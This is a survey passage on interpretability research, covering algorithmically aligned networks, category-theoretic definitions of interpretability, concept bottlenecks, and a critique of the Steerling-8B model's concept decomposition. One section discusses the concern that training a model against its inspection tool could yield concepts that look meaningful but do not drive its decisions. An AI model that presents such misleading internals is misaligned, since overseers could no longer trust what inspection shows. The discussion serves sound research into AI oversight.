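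Saldyt and Kambhampati compared networks that had the algorithm written in by hand with trained ones, using at least 128 runs for each algorithm. The trained networks averaged 94.8% on breadth-first search and 86.6% on Bellman–Ford, but their patterns of attention resembled the algorithm's only in the first few steps. Across runs, accuracy was not strongly related to how closely a network followed the algorithm. A network that departs from the textbook algorithm may be following another method that a person could understand, so these results don't prove that it is unreadable. The standard design also gave nodes no natural place to add up distances, because information about edges affected only the attention. Saldyt and Kambhampati discovered this mismatch by writing the algorithm in by hand, and they added a connection to repair it.

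GraphCast, a weather model, also passes messages around a graph. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find recognisable physical features in the model's nodes, but these features were not built into the graph structure.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study has compared how readable a network derived from categorical deep learning is with how readable an ordinary network is. The work on curve detectors, sparse autoencoders and graph circuits shows what people can find in particular networks, but it lacks a control, which would be an equally accurate network without the structure, studied by the same people with the same tools for the same amount of time.

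Researchers could run such an experiment on a small scale. For example, they could train pairs of networks to add up lists and plant in some of them the rule that reverses the answer when 777 appears. Investigators who did not know which networks had the rule would then look for it, without being allowed to run the networks on lists containing 777. If they found it more often or sooner in the structured networks, that would be direct evidence that the structure helps people see what a network is doing.

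## Architectures built around concepts people can name

Symmetry and wiring constrain how a network computes, but people still have to work out what its internal quantities mean. Some designers also try to fix those meanings before training. Judging whether they succeed requires a definition of a correct interpretation, and several groups have used category theory to write one.

### Wiring and meaning

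Tull and colleagues proposed a definition in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues build on it in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). Both papers separate a model's syntax, a diagram of boxes and wires, from its semantics, the functions the boxes compute. A functor assigns a function to each box, so joining boxes corresponds to composing functions. An interpretation then describes each box in human terms.

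Suppose a diagram has a box P that feeds a box Q, and training makes P add 1 and Q double its input. The diagram would look the same if P doubled and Q added 1, or if both did something that nobody could describe. Similarly, a diagram of a transformer shows how its layers and attention heads connect, but it is identical for a model trained on medical records, a model trained on chess games and a model with random weights. Gauderis and colleagues add that a layer may not be a sensible unit to describe, since one mechanism can spread over several layers.

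Their definition requires the description given directly to a box to match the description of the function that the box computes. Labeling P "doubles its input" violates this requirement, because P adds 1.

Checking only the model's outputs would miss some wrong explanations. For example, "double, then add 2" gives 2x + 2, which is the correct output for every input, but it misdescribes both boxes. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each description to be precise enough to reconstruct that box's function, within a chosen tolerance. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true but too vague.

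Categorical deep learning specifies a network's wiring and some equations that its functions must satisfy, but it doesn't map them into human terms. Decision trees and small linear models do have such a map, so Tull and colleagues count them as interpretable, provided their inputs mean something to the reader.

### Four symmetries between a model and its user

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) include the user in their definition of interpretability. Like Bronstein and colleagues, they cite Klein's classification of geometries. They hypothesise that four symmetries are enough to characterise interpretable models.

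*Inference equivariance* means that a person can predict the model's output. Let m be the model, h the person's own reasoning, and τ a translation of the model's variables into the person's terms. The requirement is

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x))

for every input x. Translating the input and then reasoning must give the same answer as running the model and then translating its output.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a small example. In a slightly adapted version, a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that describe a printed 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. The translation maps x₁ to "is a one", x₂ to "is red", and the output to "is even".

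| Input (x₁, x₂) | In the person's terms | Person's answer | Model's output, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | a red zero | even | 1, even |
| (0, 0) | a zero, not red | even | 1, even |
| (1, 0) | a one, not red | odd | 0, odd |

The two routes agree in all three rows, but that does not establish that they agree on red ones, which the table omits. For example, a model that returned 1 for (1, 1) would classify a red one as even. The translation also matters, because reading both values of x₁ as "is a one" would lose the distinction the person needs.

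This equation looks like f(g·x) = g·f(x), but it relates different things. In geometric deep learning the same network appears on both sides, and g changes the data. Here the model is on one side and a person on the other. The mole network satisfies its rotation equation perfectly although no doctor can predict its scores. Inference equivariance would require the doctor to predict them, so it bears directly on understanding. (It is a symmetry only in a loose sense, since a translation need not be reversible and no group is involved.)

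Barbiero and colleagues regard prediction as necessary but not sufficient, and add the other symmetries to address its weaknesses. One weakness is the number of cases a person would have to check. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to check. (It is still far fewer than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although both papers say it is more.) *Information invariance* requires a much smaller set of variables that keeps everything in the input relevant to the answer. With ten yes-or-no variables, a person would have 1,024 cases to check.

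*Concept-closure invariance* requires the variables to have the same meaning in the model as they do for the user. The definition treats a concept as a set of descriptions paired with the set of objects that satisfy all of them. A translation is sound if it keeps the same objects, as when "black" becomes the French "noir", but not when it becomes "un".

*Structural invariance* requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. For example, a student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot reason about a model that computes the XOR of two facts, x₁ and x₂. No weighted sum separates the cases correctly, because its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have the same total as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A researcher who can also use max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can write XOR as x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the same model is interpretable to the researcher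 but not to the student.

Many models fail these requirements. A decision tree over raw pixels fails concept closure because a single pixel means nothing to the user. Barbiero and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder fails structural invariance because the functions that connect its features have no defined structure. Data symmetry helps a little with information invariance. For example, a rotation-invariant network discards a photograph's orientation, but the remaining information can still be far too much to check.

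The weak point of this definition of interpretability is that it requires a description of the user's possible mental models. Barbiero and colleagues assume that one is already available, but finding one for a real doctor or regulator is a problem for psychology. The textbook author Kevin Murphy holds that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability will ever exist. Barbiero and colleagues reply that the same definition can apply to every user, with a different mental model filled in for each. That reply is reasonable, but it means nobody can apply the definition to a user until someone has described that user's mental models.

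### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The best-known way to pursue concept closure is the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of the network turns the input into values for concepts that people have named, and another part computes the answer from those values alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers. For photographs of moles, the concepts might be asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour, and the answer might be a weighted sum of the three. A doctor who sees that the value for the border is wrong can correct it and get a new answer.

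The main weakness is leakage, where a concept's value also carries information about something else. Suppose the network reports asymmetry as a number a between 0 and 1, and diagnoses cancer when 10a − 8.5 is positive. It has learned to output 0.95 for an asymmetrical mole beside a ruler and 0.80 for one without. A doctor would correctly read both values as "asymmetrical", but the scores are 1.0 and −0.5, so the network diagnoses cancer only for the mole beside the ruler. Leakage differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the network gets the concept itself wrong.

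Koh and colleagues reduced leakage by training the two parts separately and giving the second part the true concept labels. Training then cannot reduce the answer's error by encoding other information in the concept values. This does not help when the list of concepts is incomplete, which it always is for ordinary language. Ismail and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by adding a channel for information that the named concepts miss, but the channel lets some of the computation bypass those concepts.

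### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, uses such a channel. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs developed it and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It is a diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills in the tokens (words or parts of words) of each block in any order.

The named concepts come from the training text. A language model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages, and software grouped the tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then used this library to label about 11 billion passages.

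Madsen and colleagues asked nine people to examine the characteristic words of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. When people rated possible names without knowing their source, the library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people averaged 3.50. So most of the names suit the words they summarise. The study did not examine the variables inside Steerling that have those names.

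At each position in the text, the transformer produces a list of numbers h. An ordinary language model would turn h directly into scores for the possible tokens. Steerling first splits it up:

1. A small network reads h and gives each named concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Every concept has a learned direction Kᵢ. Multiplying the directions by their activations and adding them gives the known part, k̂.
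2. Another small network does the same for about 100,000 concepts that have no names and that the model discovers during training. This gives the unknown part, û.
3. Whatever is left over becomes the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û.

The model adds the three parts together and multiplies the result by a list of weights W_y for each possible token y. The score of y is therefore

k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position. Because the last step is linear, each active concept's contribution to every score can be calculated exactly.

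Madsen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. For one passage of the reply, which warns about risk and recommends diversifying, the largest contributions came from "Risk and Danger" (0.017) and "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011). The list also included "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". It shows which topics were active but not the argument for the advice, so a reply that recommended embracing the risk could produce much the same list.

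The exactness also doesn't show that the concepts are well chosen, because the definition of ε makes the three parts add up to h for any choice of concepts, including random ones. In normal use, the token scores are therefore the same as they would be without the split. Suppose the known part contributes 6 to a score, the unknown part 3 and the residual 1, for a total of 10. If the known part were badly wrong and contributed 2, the residual would contribute 5, and the total would still be 10. Barbiero drew the architecture as a diagram and likewise found that Steerling is "a residual model".

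Training has to make the split meaningful. One penalty pushes the activations to match the concept labels, another shrinks the residual, and a third discourages correlation between the known and unknown parts. Training also randomly sets some of the residual's values to zero so that the model cannot rely on them.

However, the labels cover whole passages, so the model can satisfy the penalty for a passage labeled "finance" by activating that concept on the word "the". Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes the concepts as disentangled "by construction". The sum is exact by construction, but the concepts' meanings and their separation result from training and need to be measured.

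### Accuracy and concept measures

Madsen and colleagues measured four properties before and after mid-training, a shorter stage after pretraining that used 150 billion tokens and corrected several faults. The table shows both measurements for each property, along with the value the team predicted from smaller models.

| Measure | Before | After | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
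| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.190 |
| Share of the score from concepts (maximum 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.919 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes (maximum 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.87 |

Among the small models, all four improved with more computation, although the fitted curves explain only 50% to 73% of the variation. The trends were less orderly in Steerling's own training, where the match between names and tokens peaked in the first third of pretraining and the dependence between the two parts rose sharply in the last third.

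The share of 0.876 includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much of the output comes through concepts with names a person can read. It also sums absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count. If the known part contributes 5, the unknown part −5 and the residual 1, the share is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the net score equals the residual. A language model judged the match between names and tokens. None of the four measures detects leakage inside a named concept.

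The residual also protects the model's accuracy, and Madsen and colleagues kept it after testing a network of about 1.5 billion parameters without it. Without the residual, the share was automatically 1, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual lost nearly half of the network's gain over guessing.

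With it, Steerling performs respectably for its training budget. The other models in the table used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
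| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and they differ from Steerling in their data as well as their architecture, so the table cannot show how much the concepts reduce performance. A comparison with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concepts would have shown this.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares smaller models with and without concepts, including both models that write one token at a time and diffusion models like Steerling. The error fell as a power of the computation, with exponents of 0.060 without concepts and 0.070 with them for the token-by-token models, and 0.053 and 0.072 for the diffusion models. Taken literally, these exponents mean that models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues suspect an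 artefact, because the concept module handicaps the smallest models, making up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% of Steerling.

They conclude that interpretability raises error by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. The evidence fits this, but the comparisons covered only training runs of about 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²². Its error was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted by the curve for small concept models. This is some support for the curve, but it does not show how well an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts would have done.

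### The objection from LessWrong

After the launch, the LessWrong commenter simulus described Steerling in *simulus shortform* as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder just before the output. The commenter argued that training this layer to match labelled concepts was an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. The model might then appear interpretable even though the concepts it displayed had no causal effect on its decisions.

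One worry is where the concepts sit in the model. When the model computes 17 × 23 = 391, its concept list may include arithmetic, but the multiplication happens in the underlying transformer, which is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and offer a guarantee for particular questions about an output, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

The other worry is that training could produce misleading labels. The comparison with the forbidden technique seems too strong, because the labels describe the topic of a passage, and hiding a topic would give the model no advantage. Leakage is the more likely failure, since the pressure to predict text could push extra information into the concept values. Madsen and colleagues recognised this risk, so for much of pretraining they replaced those values with the true labels at least half the time. When they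 let the replacement rate fall to zero in a small trial, accuracy was unaffected, but the match between names and tokens stayed near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when they kept replacing half the values.

Guide Labs' answer to the causal question is that people can control the model through its concepts. *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, from Guide Labs, demonstrates adding a concept to a neutral prompt, suppressing a concept, and combining several concepts. In *Alignment Without Retraining*, also from Guide Labs, suppressing the concepts behind harmful answers cut the rate of harmful outputs from 80% to 29% with no further training. The reduction is substantial and useful, even though many outputs were still harmful.

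Madsen and colleagues report a more systematic test in the technical report, where they pushed the model towards each of 72 random concepts. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
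| Concept described in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly works, although describing the concept in the prompt did about as well overall. The row before mid-training is more relevant to the objection. At that stage the concepts supplied 85% of the score by the company's measure, yet roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers steered toward them. Madsen and colleagues fixed this by injecting a concept during training and rewarding the model for activating it and for producing its characteristic words. Success after such training shows that the model has learned to respond to steering, but not that the concept was responsible for what the model wrote without steering.

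The method of intervention weakens the evidence further. To steer, the researchers add the concept's direction to the transformer's layers before the split, which changes h itself, but the exact sum predicts only the effect of editing one concept's activation while holding the residual fixed. To suppress a concept, the researchers also lower the scores of all tokens associated with it. Lowering the scores of words about explosives would disrupt bomb-making instructions in any language model, whatever had led it to write them.

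The interventions show that the concepts affect the model's outputs, but not how the model arrived at those concepts. None of these experiments tested inference equivariance, which would require people to predict Steerling's outputs from its active concepts.

There is little outside evidence. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) applies Steerling's attributions to 45 medical prompts to explain why including examples in the prompt made the model more overconfident. It finds that the largest shifts were in procedural and general reasoning concepts, and that medical concepts changed less. The finding is interesting if the attributions are sound, but the experiment does not test whether they are.

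Guide Labs also overstates its other two forms of explanation. *Steerling-8B*, the launch post, promises to show where in the training data the model's knowledge originates. The method described in the technical report retrieves passages that resemble the output, and the report claims no causal link. To find the input words that mattered, Steerling replaces each word with a blank, which is a better baseline than most because the model saw blanks throughout training. But the method also averages over points partway between the blank and the word, which the model never saw in training.

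### What each approach could borrow

Barbiero and colleagues find that concept-based designs have neglected structure. A deep network that computes the answer from the concepts behaves arbitrarily, while a weighted sum is often too weak. They propose restricting the allowed functions in advance, for example to monotone ones, so that raising a risk factor can never lower a patient's predicted risk. Categorical deep learning is a general way to impose such restrictions.

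The two approaches already share some mathematics. Barbiero and colleagues define a category whose objects are spaces of concept values and whose arrows are conditional probabilities, with maps that copy and discard values. Para uses the same two operations to share weights. Barbiero and colleagues note that designers can add parameter spaces to their category, which would bring it even closer to Para. To be interpretable, a model built in this extended category would still have to satisfy all four symmetries for a particular user.

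Gauderis and colleagues propose "compressive refinement", which could be used in categorical deep learning to revise a model's wiring after training. It rearranges the trained model into simpler parts that compute the same function. In their example, a model recognises an animal and its colour with parts that seem entangled, and the rearranged model has a separate part for each. The wiring that a designer derives from algebra before training may not be the best wiring for explaining what the network learned, and this method allows the two to differ.

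Madsen and colleagues suggest going further and rewarding a model for the concepts it uses to reach a decision, as well as for the decision. This resembles Gavranović's hope of specifying in advance which arguments a network may use, and there is already a working model to try it on. But Steerling's concepts are mostly topics, which reveal little about the steps of an argument. Such rewards would also make simulus's objection much stronger, because training would favour whatever concept list earned the reward, whether or not the underlying transformer had changed how it decides.
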